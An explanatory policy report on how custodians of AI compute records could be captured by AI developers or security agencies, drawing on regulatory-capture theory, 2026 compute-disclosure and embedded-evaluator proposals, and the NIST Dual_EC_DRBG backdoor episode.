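# Capture of compute-data custodians by AI developers or security agencies

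## Compute records, their custodians and the theory of capture

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Engineers often count it in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip working for one hour. A compute record shows who used how much compute, when, on which hardware and for what kind of work. An outsider with a year of these records could work out when a company began a large training run and how it split its chips between research and paying customers. Proposals published in 2026, described in the next section, would have AI companies keep such records and open them to some form of checking.

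The companies hold the raw data. A government that asked them for totals would have to trust figures it could not easily check, a problem economists call information asymmetry. A government department that collected the data itself would hold the trade secrets of rival firms, and might use them for purposes nobody had agreed to. A compute-data custodian is meant to address both problems by holding or checking the records as a body separate from the companies recorded and from the agencies that want access. No such body is known to be operating yet, so any forecast of how one would behave has to rest on theory and the history of comparable institutions.

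Two groups would have reason to pressure a custodian of compute records. If a law attaches duties to training runs above a certain size, a developer has a strong interest in whether the custodian counts its work as one run or three, and as training or routine service. Intelligence, police and border agencies have an interest in the same records because they show which customers, at home and abroad, are using large amounts of computing power, and where. Industry drift is a custodian's movement toward the companies it records, for example by accepting their classifications or not reporting violations. Security drift is its movement toward intelligence, police or border agencies, by giving them access beyond what its mandate or the law requires. Capture is a stronger term than either and has its own literature.

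### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Most of that literature descends from George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. The article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler treats politics as a market. The state can coerce, which no firm can, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Political parties need votes and resources, and the industry supplies both in return. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little for it to be worth the trouble of finding out.

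Some of Stigler's evidence is hard to explain without capture. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds to trucks serving only one. His evidence on occupational licensing is weaker. He tried to predict when American states would start licensing an occupation from its size and urban concentration, but more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. A reassessment in ProMarket, fifty years on, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the milder view of Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, that rules that do some good for health or safety can still favour large firms.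 A big drug company, for example, bears the cost of proving a medicine safe more easily than a small one does. Record-keeping duties for AI companies could also favour large firms without any capture.

A compute-data custodian would not set prices or license anyone, so it could not grant most of the benefits on Stigler's list. His closing remarks apply to it more directly. He thought critics of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, were wasting their time when they preached at the commissioners. To get a different commission, he argued, one would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". For a custodian, the corresponding questions are who funds it and where its staff work after they leave.

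### An overseer that can hide what it learns

In Stigler's theory, political parties sell regulation, and the agency that applies the rules has a minor role. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988), puts the agency at the centre.

Their model has three parties. A firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress, which pays the firm, does not. An agency investigates and, with some probability, discovers the truth; otherwise it discovers nothing. The agency cannot forge a finding, because its evidence is of a kind that it can show to Congress, but it can pretend to have found nothing. An efficient firm gains when the agency hides the truth, because an uninformed Congress has to leave it a profit that an informed one would have taken away. That profit is the firm's stake, and the firm will spend no more than that to keep the agency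 quiet.

Part of what the firm spends is lost on the way. To deliver $1 of value to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ (lambda) is the waste. Cash bribes risk prosecution, and officials would rather have the money than the dinners. The usual currencies are the hope of a later job with the firm, personal ties, public praise or at least the absence of public criticism, and help delivered through politicians who have influence over the agency. The agency reports honestly when

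reward for reporting ≥ firm's stake ÷ (1 + λ).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a rule attaches costly duties to large training runs, and that a developer would save $12 million if the custodian recorded one such run as routine customer service. Suppose also that each $1 of value reaching the official who decides costs the developer $3, because the favour has to be disguised, for example as a consultancy two years later. Then at most $12 million ÷ 3 = $4 million can reach the official, who stays honest only if the expected loss from misclassifying the record is larger than that. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the loss on discovery would have to exceed $20 million, which is more than almost any official has to lose.

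By the same arithmetic, if auditors raise the chance of discovery to one in two, the loss needed to deter the official falls to $8 million. If employment rules make favours twice as expensive to deliver, at $6 for each $1, at most $2 million can reach the official, and at the original odds of discovery the loss has to exceed $10 million. If lawmakers replace the single threshold with duties that rise gradually, so that misclassification saves the developer just $3 million, the loss needed falls to $5 million. Together, the three changes reduce it to $1 million, about what a ruined career might cost. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress rewards the agency for reporting, whereas in this example the official is punished for hiding, but the official makes the same comparison in both.

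Laffont and Tirole (1991) list reducing the stake first among their conclusions in the journal version of the paper. It is also the easiest conclusion to overlook, since most proposals against capture address the overseer's staff and board and leave in place the rule that makes it worthwhile to pay the overseer to lie. A related result is that a group that profits from ignorance can have more influence over such an agency than an equally rich group that wants the truth known, because the agency's discretion lies in withholding information.

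Laffont and Tirole's model fits a compute-data custodian imperfectly. Whether a workload counts as research or product development is partly a matter of judgement, so the custodian would have more room to slant its findings than an agency that can only report what it finds or stay silent. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress serves the public, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm and a policymaker who deal with each other indefinitely, while the experts who collect the evidence, and can sometimes hide it, come and go. A small technical body that recruits from a handful of AI companies would be in much the same position.

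### What a claim of capture has to show

Models like these make capture look almost inevitable, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think they have made scholars careless. For example, an 1892 letter long quoted as proof that the railways had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission shows only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted it. In the letter, Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking the commission's abolition, because with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things".

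Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as the process or result by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To establish capture, a scholar must set out a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Motive alone is not enough, and neither is benefit, because a firm may gain from a rule by accident or because the rule is good. This standard is very hard to meet. In Carpenter and Moss's judgement, the American case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, as Stigler had noted, had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there,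 they find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, which they expect to be common, the special interest reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. A custodian that missed some violations could therefore still be worth having. They also separate the older kind of capture, in which incumbents use rules to keep rivals out, from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. If a compute-records custodian drifted toward industry's interests, the capture would almost always be corrosive.

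Cultural capture, which James Kwak describes in a chapter of the same volume, is the hardest form to prove. Without being offered anything, overseers come to see problems as the industry does because they identify with its people, defer to their standing or expertise, or move in the same circles. They may not notice that their views have shifted. At a custodian, for example, former AI engineers might adopt their old colleagues' term for a type of workload. If that term also determines how the workload is classified, a large run could drop out of the reports without anyone having asked for this. Carpenter and Moss do not relax their standard for such cases. They call it capture only if the firms set out to shape the overseers' outlook for private gain and at the public's expense. That seems right as a rule for assigning blame, but people relying on the records would be misled whether or not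 the firms intended it.

### What 17 interviews found about AI policy

There is little direct evidence on AI companies. The most systematic attempt to collect some is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group. The experts they interviewed were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

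| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which risks and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts, or release only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from deference to technical or social standing |
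| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor content, co-host events, cultivate journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

Crude financial influence comes last in this list. Information management is the entry closest to a custodian's work, and interviewees gave examples such as the companies' silence about what their training data contain. A former congressional staffer warned that companies prefer to argue over technical detail, and compared such arguments to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Disputes over how to classify a compute record would be arguments of this type.

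The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseer and the organisations that it oversees or that seek its data. Some saw a serious problem, while others thought it minor until there were rules to enforce. Wei and colleagues also warn that industry can capture private auditors and standards bodies in much the same way as public agencies, so placing a custodian outside government would not by itself protect it from capture.

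The counts measure how often experts named a channel, not how well it works. Showing people a list of channels also makes them more likely to name the ones on it. The researchers did not sample at random or approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They covered US policy when no general-purpose AI rules were in force there. Most interviewees did not think that AI companies had captured US policy. The majority worried about regulation that is too weak, and only three raised the use of rules against competitors. The study looked only at companies, so it does not cover capture by security agencies.

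### Why pressure from security agencies works differently

An intelligence service has no profits to share with a custodian, but it seldom needs them to gain influence. It may be able to compel disclosure by law and forbid the custodian to tell anyone. It can also appeal to the staff's sense of duty. If their jobs require security clearances, the government decides who gets one. The government may also fund part of the custodian's budget.

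These inducements change the calculation in the earlier example. A developer's favour lost two thirds of its value because it had to be disguised, whereas an appeal to patriotism needs no disguise and costs the agency almost nothing. Secrecy also lowers the chance of discovery. If the temptation is still worth $4 million and the chance of discovery is one in fifty, the loss on discovery would have to exceed $200 million to deter the custodian. A sense of duty is hard to measure in dollars, but the direction of the change is clear, and it suggests that penalties aimed at bribery will do little against security drift.

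Two American legal scholars give opposing accounts of how companies respond when agencies want their data. Jon Michaels's *All the President's Spies* (2008) examines the partnerships that US intelligence agencies formed with private businesses after the attacks of September 2001. The businesses held more information about ordinary people than the agencies could readily collect, and could sometimes share it under fewer legal restrictions than the government faced in collecting it. Much of the cooperation was informal, which according to Michaels was a large part of its appeal, because informal agreements required no application to a judge and left little for a legislature to review.

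Ten years later, Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) described Apple, Google and Facebook as a check on the same agencies. The companies had commercial and ideological reasons to resist, and did so by insisting on formal legal process and going to court, designing products that made surveillance harder, and rallying public opinion and legislators. This resistance pushes the government into channels where courts and Congress can see what it is doing.

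Unless someone gives it reasons to resist, a custodian seems more likely to fit Michaels's account than Rozenshtein's. Rozenshtein's companies had customers who might leave, but a custodian to which companies must report by law has no customers to lose. It also could not use encryption to lock itself out of the data, as a phone maker can, because it must be able to read at least some of its records to check them.

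Laffont and Tirole found that pressures from several groups "may compound rather than cancel". In their example, a polluting firm and its environmentalist opponents both do better when Congress is uninformed. The firm keeps its profit, and the environmentalists benefit because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output. Similarly, a developer with a misclassified run and an agency with undisclosed access would both prefer that the custodian publish very little, and they would not have to conspire. The result is sensitive to the set-up, and in the original model it can reverse once Congress is able to shut the firm down. The two pressures on a custodian might also sometimes cancel out, with developers guarding their secrets against the agencies and agencies demanding accurate records from the developers.

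### Telling capture from obedience

A custodian that hands over only the records named in a valid court order is obeying the law. It has not drifted toward capture, even if the order is unwise and the agency welcomes it. It has drifted if it supplies ten years of records when the order covers one, or gives the agency a standing login because separate requests had become tiresome.

Ordinary political direction is also different from capture. If an elected legislature votes openly to narrow what the custodian collects, the mandate has changed and the custodian should follow it. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation through electorally sanctioned means less likely to count as capture than deregulation that a regulator starts itself. They do not rule out capture through legislation, since an industry can also obtain a statute that serves it at the public's expense.

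For the cases in the following sections, capture means a lasting shift of a public-purpose body away from its mandate and toward the interest of a group that worked to bring the shift about. This departs from Carpenter and Moss in two places. It puts the body's written mandate where they have the public interest, because a mandate is something that one can look up. And it lets any group be the captor. They accept this in principle, with labour unions and activists as their examples; counting an intelligence service among such groups takes the idea a step further. The test has four parts:

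1. What was the mandate, in the statute, contract or charter that applied at the time?
2. What did the body do, or stop doing, that departed from it?
3. Who gained?
4. By what route did the gain come about: a job, a budget, a board seat, a threat, a secret request, a shared outlook?

Answers to the first three questions are enough to speak of drift. The route distinguishes capture from drift, because evidence of intent and action would be found there, but it is usually the most poorly documented part. The difficulty is worse for security drift. The agency that gained may also have the power to classify the evidence, so some cases will have to stay open.

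A custodian's charter may permit cooperation with the authorities without requiring it, so a custodian that grants every request breaks no rule. In that case, it is more useful to compare the custodian's conduct with what it told the people whose records it held.

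## The compute ledgers proposed for AI companies in 2026

An earlier plan, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), proposed that cloud providers keep compute records and that regulators use them. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which developers often rent from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Providers meter usage to bill their customers, so they already have a rough record of how much computing each customer used.

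The proposal gave compute providers four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store high-level information about how customers use their machines. As verifiers, they would check who the customers are and some of what they run. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who broke the rules. Whether providers also had to report to the authorities was left to the law, so a provider could hold records for years without any agency seeing them.

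Heim and colleagues judge that billing data and basic hardware readings are probably enough to tell a large training run from the serving of customers' requests and to count the compute in each. A provider would have to read the customer's code and data to learn what data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The 2026 proposals depend on a finer distinction, between research that makes models more capable and research that does not, which a provider could hardly draw from billing data and hardware readings.

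The providers are also seldom independent of AI developers. Google develops AI models and rents out data centres, OpenAI has a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic has partnerships with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company supplies to itself, so that no company could avoid them by calling its use internal. However, some companies would then keep the records of their own conduct.

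Heim and colleagues cite airlines, banks and telephone companies as precedents. Airlines record and identify passengers, banks do the same for customers who move money, and telephone companies in some countries must retain data on their users. Police and security agencies are among the intended users of all these records.

### A rule about foreign customers

The US government took a partial step toward such a ledger in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024 that would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer connected. For a large training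 run, providers would also have reported the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model.

The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the customer-identification part was also based on a January 2021 order, which he did not revoke.

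The proposed rule used emergency powers against malicious cyber activity from abroad. A security agency that read the reports would have been using them for their stated purpose, so this would not have been security drift. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the rule to American customers working at the largest scale, in order to find AI safety risks at home. That case is harder, because the files would have had the same form as files designed for national security and would have gone to the same department.

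### The company's own log

The proposals of November 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI development and wants companies to slow it down. Under its scheme, called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), an AI company regularly reports how it divides its compute among different uses, and an outside auditor checks the report.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on something like VCAD. If a company promised to delay a training run, or to keep a new model away from its own researchers for a month, it could break either promise on computers that nobody is watching. An auditor would have to confirm both that the compute in view is doing what the company claims and that there is no other compute.

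A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how it might work. First, the company logs every workload in a database, along with the GPU-hours it used. For a research job, the log also records the employee who owns it, with links to the code, the datasets, and any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. For a customer's request, the log records the customer's access key or sign-in, the model, and the amount of text processed. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not retain inputs or outputs.

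The table lists the main fields. Dean and Larsen supply the fields, and the other three columns are inferences from them.

| Field in the log | What a rival could learn | What a developer might want to obscure | What an intelligence agency could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Who the customers are, which researchers work on what | Whether a job was internal | Who is using large amounts of compute |
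| Chip type and GPU-hours | Hardware supply and costs | The size of a training run | Whether a customer has access to restricted chips |
| Time window | When a new model may appear | When a run began | A customer's pattern of activity |
| Model | Names and use of unreleased models | Use of a model that it promised to hold back | Which capabilities a customer has |
| Code and datasets | Research methods | What the research was for | Technical secrets, mainly of value to foreign services |
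| Transcripts | Customers' business plans | Little, for ordinary customer use | What customers asked and what they received |
| Whether customer use feeds training | Sources of training data | Research reported as customer service | Little |

A rival would want nearly everything in the log, so no company will hand it to a body that it suspects of leaking. A security agency would mostly want the rows about customers. A no-retention agreement keeps a customer's transcripts out of the log, but the log still shows which models the customer used, when, and how heavily.

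Next, the company sorts the workloads. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, estimates how much of its hardware stood idle, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate "capabilities" work from the rest. Dean and Larsen give the example of an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for other research, and 4% for software that monitors for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% is customer use that the company also feeds back into training.

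The company then publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Each report also describes perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If the draws are independent, a project that used a tenth of that category's compute has about a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used a hundredth has only a 26% chance, but if it ran for a year it would almost certainly appear in at least one of the 26 reports. This sampling takes little effort and lets outsiders judge some of the company's classifications for themselves.

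Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. They add in the copy on the project's blog that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

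### The line around capabilities work

Dean and Larsen classify work as capabilities work if it makes AI systems more capable to any degree, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that they cannot give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. The rule's breadth prevents a company from excluding a project just by showing that it has some safety benefit. But the company is the first to decide when an effect on capabilities is too small to count. An auditor who sees only the finished categories, or who learned the field from the company's engineers, may never question that decision. Industry drift would probably look like a slowly growing list of agreed exceptions.

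A company's incentive to classify capabilities research as other work depends on what it gains by doing so. If it only has to disclose its figures, understating this research gets it better press. But Larsen and Dean also propose a cap, and roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. Under a cap, each GPU-hour of capabilities research that a company classifies as other work lets it do another hour of the restricted research.

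According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the filing put the compute and infrastructure bill of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. One percent of that is about $90 million, and a single disputed project could account for that much. The $90 million is the cost of the compute, not the profit from relabelling it, but it is far more than the $12 million at stake in the previous section's hypothetical example.

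The same filing shows that the public can already get a coarse split of compute spending. Serving customers took at most 27% of the bill, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. These accounting categories do not separate safety research from capabilities research, but they appear in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Dean and Larsen want companies to eventually report compute through a similar channel. They would start with the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law, and then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

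Anthropic has already drawn such a line for itself. In November 2026 it said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt. It also objects that Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to the start of its next large training run when nobody outside the company had seen the original date. A verified log would help with the second objection, because a run of that size would show up in it. It would help with the first only if someone other than the company could overrule how the work is classified.

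Lifland wants third-party auditors, "ideally with government support". If the company selects and pays its auditor, the auditor risks losing the contract by disputing too many classifications. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat tested this problem directly.

### Customers, locations and government support

An intelligence agency would have little use for the published percentages. It would want the data in the underlying database, and security drift would begin with access to individual rows. An auditor needs some user information to tell whether a workload came from a customer or from the company's own staff, but in most cases a code that stays the same for each customer across reports would work as well as the customer's name. If the auditor never receives the names, an agency has to request them from the company, which has lawyers who can object and a reason to do so because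 it could lose customers.

Transcripts are more sensitive, and the case for letting an auditor read them in bulk is weak. A sample might be enough to show whether what a company calls customer service really is customer service, and a full archive would contain what many people asked an AI in private.

The log that Dean and Larsen describe has no field for a chip's location, but Lifland thinks nearly every proposal requires an auditor to verify which chips a company has as well as how it uses them. An auditor probably couldn't do that without learning where the data centres are and roughly what each contains. Military planners and export-control officials would both value that information.

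Congress has considered having the government collect some of this information directly. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be, and the department could keep its own record of each chip's location and current user, without a separate custodian.

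Governments could support auditors with money, legal powers, or technical help from a body such as the US AI testing centre. Each has the advantage of making an auditor less dependent on the companies, but officials could also threaten to withdraw it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to see more of how AI companies automate their own research, but they rule out any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Their example of misuse is the concentration of power in a few companies, though access by security agencies would also count.

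### Evaluators inside the companies

VCAD was still a proposal in November 2026, but outside evaluators had already begun work inside one company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' position, because bank supervisors have legal authority and do not need the bank's invitation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same as Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

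Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public but may not reveal what they cover. This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

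Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute information as too commercially sensitive to publish and offers evaluators access to it instead. That puts METR closer than anyone else to the position of a compute-data custodian, although its task is to assess risk, not to keep a ledger. The exclusion of customer data is a barrier to security drift, because METR cannot pass on data it never sees. It would also prevent METR from carrying out a full VCAD audit on the same terms, since METR could not check the figure for customer use.

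Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator has little to evaluate without that access. NDTV reports concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

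METR has been unusually open about the effects of this dependence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets could be made public. METR then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

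Any company could leave the pilot for any reason before approving its material, without the public hearing of it. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also writes that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

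This is not capture by the four-part test in the previous section, because METR did what its agreements provided for and disclosed the compromises itself. But a custodian of compute records could not accept the same terms. If a company can withdraw silently, readers cannot tell whether a missing report means that nothing was wrong or that the company disliked the auditor's findings. Laffont and Tirole's model of collusion depends on this kind of silence.

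By the autumn, METR had better disclosure terms but could show less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came from a review separate from the embedded team, begins by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

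Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons may well be sincere. They would also apply to a detailed compute log, so a custodian should expect developers to raise them about every figure more specific than a percentage.

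METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what it learns. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. These measures protect companies against leaks and disloyal staff, but codenames offer little defence against a demand from an agency with legal authority.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It later announced that it would allow embedded evaluators in some form, according to *AI #197* by the blogger thezvi.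 Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to staff, who will say less if they fear for their jobs.

Compute records could be useful even if embedded evaluators do well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. A statement that 64% of compute went to capabilities research is at least structured enough to verify or refute, although it is hard to define exactly what counts as capabilities research.

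### Who would hold the records

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the largest US AI companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not make anyone responsible for keeping compute records. It is also voluntary, and CNBC listed the evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines as unanswered questions.

The 2025 texts of two California bills dealt with AI auditors, though neither proposed a scheme for keeping compute records. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' safety measures, and revoke a designation if a material change compromised the organisation's independence from the AI industry. That clause covered only independence from the industry, so an organisation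 could have met it while being too close to an intelligence agency.

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Enforcing a speed limit would require records, and existing plans differ on who would hold them. Heim and colleagues would leave them with the cloud provider, Dean and Larsen would leave them with the AI company, and the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department hold records of where exported chips are located.

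VCAD could gradually produce a separate body that holds the records, though none of these plans begins by founding one. An auditor that checks a company every two weeks has good reason to keep copies, if only to compare one period with the next. If it audits several companies, it will soon hold the most complete picture of AI development outside the companies themselves. It would then be a compute-data custodian in practice, but its contract would have been written for an auditor, and there might be no agreed way to respond when an agency first asks for the files.

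## NIST under pressure from the NSA, AI companies and the White House

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and has no power to punish anyone. In 2006 it published an encryption guideline that included an algorithm from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. The NSA could probably break that algorithm. Since 2023 NIST has also housed the government's main centre for testing AI models. The centre needs the cooperation of AI companies, and during 2026 White House officials took a growing part in directing it.

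NIST held no compute records in either case, but a compute-data custodian would probably also have a small technical staff that needs help from larger organisations with their own interests.

### How a random-number generator can have a trapdoor

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that look random. A program called a pseudorandom generator produces these numbers from a hidden internal value, its state. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read most of what the system encrypts, however strong the encryption is.

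NIST's 2006 guideline offered a choice of four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used elliptic curves. On these curves it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. The generator came with two fixed, public points, P and Q. In simplified form, it took its current state s at each step and computed:

output = s × Q

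next state = s × P

Someone who sees the output cannot recover s, and so cannot find the next state. But suppose that whoever chose the points started with Q, picked a secret number d, and set P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result is the generator's next state, which determines every later number it produces. To everyone else, P and Q look like unrelated points, because finding d is as hard as finding s. The real generator left 16 bits off each output, but someone who knew d could quickly try all 65,536 ways of filling them in.

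### Why NIST kept the algorithm

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a standing panel of outside advisers, gives the fullest account of how this generator got into a government standard. The committee recruited seven experts, including Edward Felten of Princeton University, Vint Cerf of Google and Steve Lipner of Microsoft, and published their individual assessments with the report.

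NIST adapted its guideline from the work of X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST and the NSA both took part in X9, and each contributed two of the four generators. NIST's staff were short of time and concentrated on the designs closest to their expertise. Nobody at NIST was then an expert on elliptic curves, according to Felten's assessment, and the NSA had far more expertise, so NIST deferred to the agency.

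In 2005, outside researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor. X9 and NIST responded by adding a method for users to generate their own points, but they kept the NSA's points as the default, and NIST would validate only products that included them. In 2006, outside researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. Dropping more bits from each output would have removed the bias. People later realised that this would also have closed the trapdoor, because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

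NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had not changed the design because the Defense Department was already using it and because they thought a trapdoor was unlikely. In 2007 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote about the problem in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

One NIST employee later told the reviewers that the staff should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have a trapdoor. Instead, they had tried to decide whether a trapdoor existed, which required judging the NSA's honesty, and NIST had no means of investigating that. Published mathematics was enough to show that a trapdoor was possible.

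The legal relationship between the agencies also encouraged NIST to defer to the NSA. A statute requires NIST to consult the NSA on its standards. Under a 1989 memorandum, either agency could take a disagreement to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and then it could go to the president. NIST could not act until the disagreement was resolved. Felten thought the NSA might have read this as a veto. The agencies dropped the provision in 2010, four years after the guideline came out, but a joint working group still reviews NIST's security techniques before the public sees them.

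### What is documented and what is inferred

In 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported that the NSA was undermining encryption standards (Access Now, *It's not you, it's me*). They drew on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the press reports claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it. By then more than 50 validated products or components contained the generator, and some versions of a widely known encryption library from the company RSA used it by default.

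The NSA contributed the generator and supplied the points. NIST knew in 2005 that whoever supplied the points could hold a trapdoor, but kept them after the NSA argued against changes. A leaked document describes an NSA programme to "influence policies, standards, and specification" for commercial encryption and to insert weaknesses into products.

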